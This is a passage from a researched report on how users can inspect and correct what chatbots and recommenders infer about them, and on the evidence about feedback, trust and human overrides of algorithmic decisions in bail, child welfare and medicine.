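| What can outlast a deletion | Saved memories outlast the chats they came from; logs of deleted ones can last 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years | Memory entries outlast the chats they came from |

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that the sources listed under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Anthropic, by contrast, says its list of topics contains everything Claude remembers. Even if the list covers all of Claude's notes, it may not cover everything Claude can find, because deleting a topic doesn't delete the conversation it came from. A user who wants the information gone has to delete the chat as well.

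Asking a chatbot what it has stored about you can't replace a proper record. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) found that Gemini's answers were inconsistent and didn't always include everything it had stored.

Editing is easy in all three products, but deleting can take some work. To remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory, a user may have to clear it from the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. In Claude's older system, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from the memory summary. In the new system, the entries stay until the user deletes them separately, so anyone used to the old one could easily assume that deleting the conversation is enough.

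Temporary chats avoid some of this trouble by never adding to memory, but they aren't deleted immediately. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*, and Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours.

#### Whether an edit changes anything

Ellis tried the fourth test on Gemini. She had told it that she had two cats, and then typed an instruction to remove that fact. Afterwards Gemini could no longer output the number of cats, but it retained the information that she had changed something about cats, which revealed the subject of the deleted fact.

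Asking a system directly about a fact is also a fairly weak test, because it can stop mentioning the fact but still use it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option, for example, reduces future references to information without deleting its source. A better check would be to ask for something the change should affect, such as a shopping list, which should leave out cat food if the user has no cats. Repeating the request several times would help, since a chatbot's answers vary anyway.

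Some users think the move to summaries has made their edits less effective. In the forum discussion, one person had used saved memories to store exact working rules, such as when ChatGPT should patch a draft instead of rewriting it. This user could find and fix a wrong note when the notes were separate, but couldn't tell from a summary what the model had on record and what it was inferring. An OpenAI representative replied that the summary isn't meant to replace saved memories, and users can switch back to the list where that option is available. These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, and casual users may prefer a summary that needs no upkeep. Still, a shorter record is harder to correct precisely, even though it is easier to read.

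Claude gives users more say over whether it stores sensitive information. By default, it doesn't save information on topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can switch this on, and Claude then notifies them each time it saves sensitive information. It won't save some information, such as immigration status, even if the user asks. This is Anthropic's own description, and an audit like Dash and colleagues' would show how well Claude follows these rules in practice.

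### The guesses inside the model

Stored notes are only part of the information a chatbot holds about its user. A language model's internal numbers also come to reflect a guess about who is typing, based on clues in the conversation. Memory pages don't show these guesses. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that shows them to the user.

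They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose internal numbers, or activations, researchers can read. They used language models to write thousands of conversations by imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class, then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict each trait from the activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability with the same curve that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the difference between two scores.

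For example, if there were two activations instead of 5,120, with values (1, 0.5), and the probe for "older adult" had weights (2, -2), the weighted sum would be (2 × 1) + (-2 × 0.5) = 1. The probe would convert this to a 73% chance that the model is treating the user as an older adult.

To change the guess, the program adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model is writing. In the example, adding (-1, 1) gives (0, 1.5). The total falls to -3 and the probability to 5%, and the model continues from the altered numbers. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for changing the guess because those probes steered the model better than the ones used for reading it.

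The dashboard beside the chat shows the top guess for each trait and a confidence percentage. A user who disagrees can click an arrow to fix the trait, and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

#### What the dashboard revealed

The edits clearly changed the answers. For each trait, Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions under opposite settings, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings between 93% and 100% of the time. Some of the changes were alarming. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but it said there were no direct flights when the user's social class was set to low.

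Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, compared with at least 94% on the invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

A dashboard can accurately show what a model assumes about a user even when the assumption is wrong, which helps the user spot the mistake. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model was treating him as a woman, as the dashboard showed. When he asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and set his social class to low, the model gave him an eight-day trip. Nearly half of the participants found some kind of biased answer, and a few got more detailed replies after setting their gender to male.

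TalkTuner does well on three of the tests. The guesses are in plain words, users can change them with a click, and the answers change in response. It is far from complete, since it covers only four traits that the researchers chose in advance, and a model may well be responding to many others. The evidence is also thin, as the participants were mostly students and researchers and the model was an early one by 2026 standards. The method needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't build such a dashboard for a closed commercial chatbot.

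#### Successors

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested the idea on a larger group of 246 people, but showed them the chatbot's own tendencies, such as sycophancy, instead of its picture of the user. People were poor at judging these internal scores unaided, and the display improved their judgments by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. A display that followed the whole conversation helped more than a static one.

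*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes Latent Mirror, a tool for inspecting and editing an assistant's model of its user. In its example, a user wonders why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. Latent Mirror would search the past conversations and the model's activations together, and might show that the model had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom mentioned once in passing. The user could then suppress the inference. This would add to TalkTuner the evidence behind each conclusion, which Kay wanted for Jane's newspaper. Latent Mirror is still only a design, and finding the right activations for an open-ended complaint is likely to be much harder than reading TalkTuner's four traits with probes trained for them.

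### Buttons and sliders for recommenders

Recommenders have mostly let people object to a suggestion without showing them what led to it. The best-known test of such controls is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button to YouTube videos for rejecting recommendations. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group of volunteers, and sent nothing for a control group. The study compared how often each group then got recommendations similar to the videos they had rejected.

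| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

A person who used YouTube's "Not interested" button would still have got 89 of every 100 unwanted recommendations. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics. That is a fair point about the design, but people who press the button may well expect it to filter out more.

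A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024) by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, got a very different result. The audit used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to try to get rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, but it had little effect on the suggestions that appear beside a video.

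Both findings can be right, because Mozilla's volunteers were ordinary viewers who rejected a video when they felt like it, while the automated accounts did nothing but give negative feedback on one subject. Feedback that works only with that much persistence is of limited use to most people. Many also don't know they can give it. In Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, 44% were unaware of the "Not interested" button.

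In 2025 and 2026, several platforms added controls for topics instead of single videos. TikTok introduced sliders in June 2025 that let people see more or less of subjects such as sport or travel. In December, Instagram added a page that lists the topics it has inferred from the Reels (short videos) a person watches and lets them add or remove topics. Threads began letting people ask for changes in February 2026 by writing a post that opens with "Dear Algo".

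Instagram's page comes closest to a scrutable user model because it shows the platform's conclusions about a user as well as accepting requests. But a list of topics may leave out much of what the recommender has learned. A viewer could remove "true crime" and still get the same videos because people with similar habits watch them. Mozilla's method, which includes a control group whose button does nothing, would be a good way to measure how often that happens.

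### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them easily from the place where the recommendations appear. Small companies are generally exempt.

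Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A feed of the newest posts from followed accounts is one way to comply.

Neither rule gives people a scrutable user model. *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency* quotes a later definition by Kay and colleagues, in which people should be able to scrutinise both the model of themselves and "the associated personalisation processes". Article 27 covers the processes in general terms, so a viewer can learn that watch time counts, but not what the platform has concluded from her own watch time. The right to a copy of one's personal data, which Dash and colleagues' participants used, comes closer to showing people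 the model, though a raw data file is hard for most people to read. Article 38 lets people leave a profiled feed, which is useful but doesn't help someone who wants a better profiled feed.

There are few public figures on how many Europeans choose the alternative, but the way a platform presents the choice surely affects how many do. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that Meta was breaking the rules because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. In terms of the four tests, users could make the edit, but it didn't last. The court ordered Meta to make the choice persist.

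### What inspection costs

A readable profile gathers facts once scattered across hundreds of chats onto one page, which makes them easier to find for the user and for anyone else who gets into the account. At work, other people may have lawful access. Anthropic states that owners of an organisation's account can't view or edit individual members' memories, but that administrators can export all memory data. Reading the profile can also be unpleasant. Five of the 19 people who tried TalkTuner described its guesses about them as uncomfortable, though one of the five said that if the model was always there, "I'd rather see it".

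Users have to check the notes themselves. Thirty-two notes take only a few minutes to read, but they change as the person goes on chatting, so checking once isn't enough. Dash and colleagues suggest reducing the need for checking with a tool that warns people before they send a message likely to produce a sensitive memory, and offers another wording. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages prevented the system from linking the sensitive information to the user. The warnings interrupt the conversation but leave users with less to clean up later.

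People can also use the controls in ways the designers didn't intend. If a chatbot gives safer answers to users it takes for children, a teenager who can set the age to "adult" can switch the protection off. Publishing ranking rules carries a similar risk. X's published code showed how heavily its ranking favoured replies, which gave anyone who read it a reason to write posts that start arguments. These are reasons to restrict a few fields or keep some details of a ranking formula private, but not to hide from people what a system has concluded about their taste in films.

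False reassurance is harder to deal with, because the user has no way to notice it. Someone who reads a short, accurate summary and deletes the one line she dislikes may reasonably believe she has removed that fact from the system. But an old chat may still contain it, a connected app may supply it again, or the model may infer it again from the way she writes. Google warns that Gemini's behaviour may not change until days after someone deletes an email or a photo from a connected app. OpenAI warns in a help article that the summary is incomplete, but the warning would be more useful beside the summary itself, where people decide whether to trust it.

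## How giving feedback and having control affect trust

Tools for correcting and adjusting a system can change how people feel about it and how they use it, even when the system itself stays the same. For example, someone who deletes a fact from her chatbot's notes may trust the chatbot more afterwards, even if the fact remains in an old chat.

Four outcomes are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, roughly a person's expectation that a system will help her reach her goals when the result is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably". Satisfaction is how pleased people are with the experience. Willingness to use a system is a choice, which researchers can observe by offering an alternative. Correct reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so measuring it requires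 knowing the right answers.

People can trust a system more while becoming worse at judging when to rely on it. Suppose Alice's email program suggests folders for 100 messages and is right about 80. At first she accepts 70 of the right suggestions and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions. Then the program lets her describe each message before it makes a suggestion. She feels more involved and says she trusts it more, but it is still right about only 80 messages. She now accepts 76 of the right suggestions and rejects only two of the wrong ones. She accepts 94 suggestions instead of 78, but her correct decisions fall from 82 to 78, fewer than the 80 she would have made by accepting everything.

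In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) had 28 people identify unfamiliar birds with a simulated AI adviser that was right 63% of the time. When people simply asked for advice, they agreed with it in 34% of cases. When they first described the bird's features, they agreed in about half, although the adviser ignored their descriptions. In the most collaborative version, the odds of accepting wrong advice roughly doubled, and people accepted 47% of the right suggestions and 50% of the wrong ones. Three-quarters of participants preferred this version for future use. Their trust ratings didn't differ detectably between versions, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

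### Correcting draws attention to errors

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 photographs. Some people fixed the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. They believed the program was learning from them, and waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. Over three rounds, the program's apparent accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

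People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a program more if it improved after their corrections. They suggest that errors became more memorable because fixing one took effort, while confirming a correct result took almost none. People may also have resented the extra work. The effect on trust was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The experiment didn't measure whether people relied on the program when they should have, since nobody had to make a decision based on the boxes.

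Unlike the others, the people who made corrections also believed that the program was learning. The first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two factors, with 107 participants and accuracy held at 80%. Believing that the program was learning made no detectable difference. People who corrected boxes took a more negative view of how the program had changed, but they didn't trust it significantly less, and the difference in their estimates of its accuracy was borderline (a reported p-value of 0.050, where significance normally requires less than 0.05).

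Honeycutt and colleagues still write in their abstract that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which describes the 2020 results better than the new ones. The new experiment isn't an independent replication, because the data for two of its four groups came from the 2020 experiment. It gives some support to the idea that correcting makes people more critical, but weakens the case that correcting reliably reduces trust.

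#### When the feedback is partly a matter of opinion

The other two experiments, with 144 crowdworkers and 94 students, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was right 80% of the time and showed the five words that had contributed most to each choice. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose better words. Rating words is more subjective than judging whether a box contains a face, because people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most.

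Feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. In the experiment with faces, people in every group thought the program was getting worse. In the other, people in every group thought it had become more accurate, though it hadn't. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an objective error feels to people like cleaning up after a faulty system, while giving an opinion feels like teaching the system to think as they do.

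This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The passages' subjects were objective too, and people who corrected them trusted the program no less than people who gave no feedback. Teaching also can't explain why people who had taught the program nothing saw it improve too. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity alone, and that a list of words explains a decision better than a box around a face does. The groups were also small, so the experiments could have missed an effect as modest as the one from 2020.

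### Seeing flaws without being able to fix them

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied explanations and feedback together. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes model had classified as about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some people could give no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label (instance-level feedback), and some named three words that the model should use (feature-level feedback). The model in the first experiment had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate, while the model in the second had learned from 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

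The table shows what percentage of people agreed that they would be frustrated using the model for their boss's email, and what percentage agreed that they would trust it to sort that email.

| Explanation | Feedback | Frustrated (weak model) | Trusting (weak model) | Trusting (strong model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| None | Labels | 27% | 73% | 70% |
| None | Words | 23% | 77% | 63% |
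| Shown | None | 73% | 30% | 73% |
| Shown | Labels | 62% | 38% | 77% |
| Shown | Words | 48% | 45% | 83% |

With the weak model, the worst combination was showing people its reasoning without letting them correct it. Explanations exposed the model's poor choices of words, which increased frustration and reduced trust. Letting people give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. The two effects were roughly additive, with no significant interaction, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing the flaws was worse for people who couldn't fix them. People's comments suggest that they mainly objected to the model's quality.

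With the strong model, explanations had no consistent effect. The clearest result was that asking for words without showing any explanation reduced trust, compared with doing neither. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people don't want to give detailed advice without knowing why the model needs it. They recommend offering explanations and feedback together, at least for simple systems like this one.

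Compared with people who gave no feedback, people who named words thought the weak model was less accurate but trusted it more. This result helps connect the research with Honeycutt and colleagues' work. Working on the errors may have made people notice them more, while the chance to fix them may have made them easier to accept. Because the task had objective answers, the result also shows that objective corrections don't always reduce trust.

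Part of that trust came from hope that the model would improve, because it didn't use anyone's feedback during the session. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, the weak model's accuracy rose to 84% with labels and 86% with words. But 53% of the people who had given no feedback also expected the model to get an email right after previously getting it wrong. Some thought such programs improve with use. A designer who offers no way to teach a system should therefore tell users that it isn't learning.

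### A little control over the result

In these experiments, people could expect their corrections to improve the model later. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) instead tested the effect of giving people immediate control over the result. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. In the first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model's predictions, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

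When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could change any 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did. The two groups that could make changes predicted more accurately than the first group, mainly because more of them used the model.

A second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control they needed to choose the model. Without adjustments, 47% chose it. When they could adjust its predictions by up to 10, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. People limited to two percentiles changed predictions by only 1.3 on average. Even two percentiles would barely correct a prediction that is wrong by 17, so people seemed to want some say in the result more than the power to fix it. In a related study, the option to adjust increased the appeal of another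 person's predictions about as much as the model's, so the preference for control may have little to do with algorithms.

In the third study, 818 people saw how a first round of predictions had turned out before choosing a method for the second. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied than those who hadn't, and they were about as satisfied with a limit of 10 percentiles as with complete freedom. They were also more willing to use the model unadjusted in the second round (30% compared with 12%). Average errors in that round were 17.9 percentiles for people who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own method, so these groups may have differed in other ways, but the limit appears to have prevented large, harmful changes.

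#### Replications

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the main test with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. In their preregistered study of 280 people, 51.1% of those offered a fixed model chose it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Graphs showing how weather and time of day affected the predictions made no significant difference to people's choices. Control seems to increase willingness to use a model more reliably than explanations do.

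The evidence for a benefit to accuracy is weaker. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the student-ranking task with 292 people, who chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust it raised this by seven percentage points and increased their confidence in the final predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100.

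But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did better with control because many would otherwise have relied on their own, much worse predictions. Sele and Chugunova compared two equally good sources, so choosing the algorithm more often didn't improve accuracy. Control increased willingness to use the algorithm in both studies, but it didn't help people recognise bad advice.

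### Which outcome to aim for

The kind of control may explain much of the difference between these results. Adjusting a prediction immediately protects the user's own bonus from a mistake, whereas redrawing a box around a face is extra work for a user who gains nothing from the corrected photograph and soon meets another error. None of these experiments varied both the effort of correcting and the control it gave, so this remains a guess. It suggests that a correction should fix the user's immediate problem as well as supply a training example, as happens when Alice drags Bob's message to the right folder.

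Designers should aim first for correct reliance, because it determines whether people make better decisions with the system. Trust is useful when it matches the system's accuracy. Suppose checking a suggestion takes one minute and missing a mistake wastes ten, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A user who thinks the system is 95% accurate won't check. If it is really 80% accurate, she loses an average of two minutes on each unchecked suggestion and would save a minute by checking. Lowering her estimate to 80% would therefore help her. But if the system really is 95% accurate, the same fall in trust would make her spend a minute checking each suggestion to avoid an average loss of half a minute.

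Lower trust in Smith-Renner and colleagues' weak model was probably appropriate. Participants classified 91% of the emails correctly themselves and got only 1% wrong (they were unsure about the rest), so they had good reason to doubt a model that was wrong about one email in four. Explanations helped them see its weakness. Giving feedback made them trust the model more before it had learned anything, and even the improved model would have made more mistakes than they did.

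Too little trust can also be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted, and accidents increased. If correcting a system does lead users to give its errors too much weight, Honeycutt and colleagues suggest telling them when they have spent a disproportionate amount of time on its weaknesses. After each correction, Alice's program could show how many recent messages she had left where it put them, though some of those might be mistakes she hadn't noticed.

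Willingness to use a system is a sensible goal when the system does better than its users would alone, as Dietvorst and colleagues' model did. Satisfaction matters too, since annoyed users may stop giving feedback or leave. But neither measures whether people can tell good advice from bad. A designer can test this by including some cases with known answers and counting separately how often people accept right and wrong suggestions. If a new control raises both rates equally, people are accepting more suggestions but are no better at spotting mistakes.

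## When a human override improves decisions

Alice overrides her email program whenever she drags a message out of the folder it chose. She knows her own mail, so she is usually right. Judges, doctors and loan officers also overrule software, often with much less reason to be sure of themselves. They can do so in several ways:

| Kind of override | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A person blocks an output without replacing it | A programmer stops a coding agent from deleting a file |
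| Substitution | A person makes a different decision before the system's output takes effect | A judge releases a defendant whom a risk tool recommended detaining |
| Reversal after the fact | A person undoes a decision that has already taken effect | A bank unfreezes an account that its fraud detector froze |
| Appeal | The affected person asks someone to look again | A rejected applicant asks for a loan officer's review |
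| Shutdown | A person stops the whole system | A warehouse worker presses a robot's emergency stop |

A person can veto an output just by knowing that it is bad, but replacing it requires a better answer. Someone who reverses a decision later may know how it turned out, but the harm may already have happened. An appeal can bring in facts that the system never had. Shutting the system down prevents further mistakes but also stops its good decisions.

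### When an override raises accuracy

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a person reverses 100 of them. Each reversal either fixes an error or introduces one, so

correct decisions = 900 + errors fixed - errors introduced

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person reverses 100 of the 1,000. If 40 of the reversed decisions were errors, 900 + 40 - 60 = 880 decisions are now correct, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If 60 were errors, it rises to 92%. The break-even point is 50. Reversing 100 decisions at random would correct about ten errors and lower accuracy to about 82%, so a person can be better than chance at spotting errors and still make the results worse. Her reversals raise accuracy only if errors are more than five times as common among the decisions she reverses as among all the model's decisions.

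Overrides improve decisions when the person is right more often than the system in the cases she overrides. Her accuracy across all cases matters less. A person who would get only 70% right alone can improve a model that gets 90% right, provided she steps in only when she has information the model doesn't. Overrides can help even if most of them are wrong, because with more than two options the person and the system can both be wrong. If Alice moves 100 messages, and the program had 30 of them right while she gets 45 right, she gains 15 correct decisions even though most of her choices were mistakes.

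Human overrides improve accuracy only when they fix more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as models improve. Suppose a reviewer reverses 60% of a model's errors and 5% of its correct decisions. If the model is 90% accurate, then in 1,000 decisions she fixes 60 errors and introduces 45, a net gain of 15. If the developer replaces it with a 99% accurate model and her reversal rates stay the same, she fixes six errors and introduces about 50, which lowers accuracy to roughly 95%.

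Appeals have an advantage because the affected people help select which decisions get reviewed. Suppose half of the 100 people with a wrong decision appeal, along with 5% of the 900 others. That makes 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones, so even a reviewer who granted them all would correct slightly more decisions than they made wrong. However, nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour, and many people with a good case never appeal.

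### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how experienced staff respond when a system goes wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. But some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

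De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen in 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled so by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Home visits supported these choices, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with too low a score and in 15% of the rest.

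The workers only partly resisted the tool's errors, since they still investigated most of the families it had flagged by mistake. The study also judges their decisions largely against the tool's corrected score, which can be wrong too. But it shows trained people catching real errors in real cases, which is rare in this field.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working conditions helped. Workers could draw on the call and open the original records, which still contained the missing information. They had also learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

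### Bail judges

The best-known evidence against overrides comes from bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

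It is hard to measure whether the judges were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could look at judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk and use the results to estimate what similar defendants detained by other judges would have done. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency or strictness alone did not count as a mistake. For example, they compared the defendants released by a judge with an 80% release rate with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

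On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

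Angelova and colleagues found that the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even with several hundred cases each. This makes it hard to let only good judges override the algorithm.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. When shown the recommendation, the judge departed from it about a quarter of the time, usually to release someone without the cash bail that the tool recommended. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. But always following the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble, and would have led to significantly more wrong decisions when the outcome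 measured was new violent crime.

These results are interim, and they don't directly contradict the findings on the 62 judges. The Dane County tool was harsher than the judge, and needless harshness counts as an error in this analysis. Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, remove differences in harshness before comparing skill. A judge may therefore improve on a tool by correcting its harshness without being any better at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The dispute has had limited practical stakes so far, because *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

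### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

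The average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis shows this with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
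| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. That would explain the results in the table well, since people who can't recognise a fake review also struggle to tell when the AI has misjudged one. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Most of these experiments took place outside real workplaces, and their results vary widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. If systems have since overtaken people at more tasks, more human-AI combinations will now do worse than the AI alone.

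### Trials in medicine

Recent medical trials provide better evidence for AI assistance than for doctors' ability to overrule it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the strongest of them. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists' overrides contributed to the result.

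A smaller trial did include such a comparison. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 on written cases scored 76%, not significantly better than the 74% scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could consult it evidently ignored or overruled a good deal of sound advice. But this was only one trial, and it used written cases rather than real patients, who may leave things out or describe symptoms badly.

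Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has a tool called AI Consult in its records system. It reads a clinician's notes as the clinician writes them and issues a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared care with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

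Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed this with a 2025 randomised trial of 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Failures were rare in both groups, so there were few for the tool to prevent.

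Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At most 232 of those were outright rejections, so at least 484 involved following the advice fully or in part. Following good advice only partly was apparently a more common problem than rejecting it.

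### What defeats an override

#### Automation bias and lack of time

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite evidence that it is wrong. People may act on a bad recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of AI-trained physicians who were free to reject the AI's advice. Half got sound advice on six cases, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to Patel's summary in a newsletter, the first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 23 points lower.

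People also reject algorithms' advice when they should follow it, as Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion shows. Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and doses, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites reviews in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. We can't tell from the rate alone whether the doctors were right. A doctor who dismisses 96 of 100 warnings may be right every time because those warnings were trivial, or may have stopped reading them. Heavy workloads and repeated warnings make doctors more likely to stop reading.

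Lack of time makes both problems worse. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail hearings generally lasted under five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report.

#### Missing information

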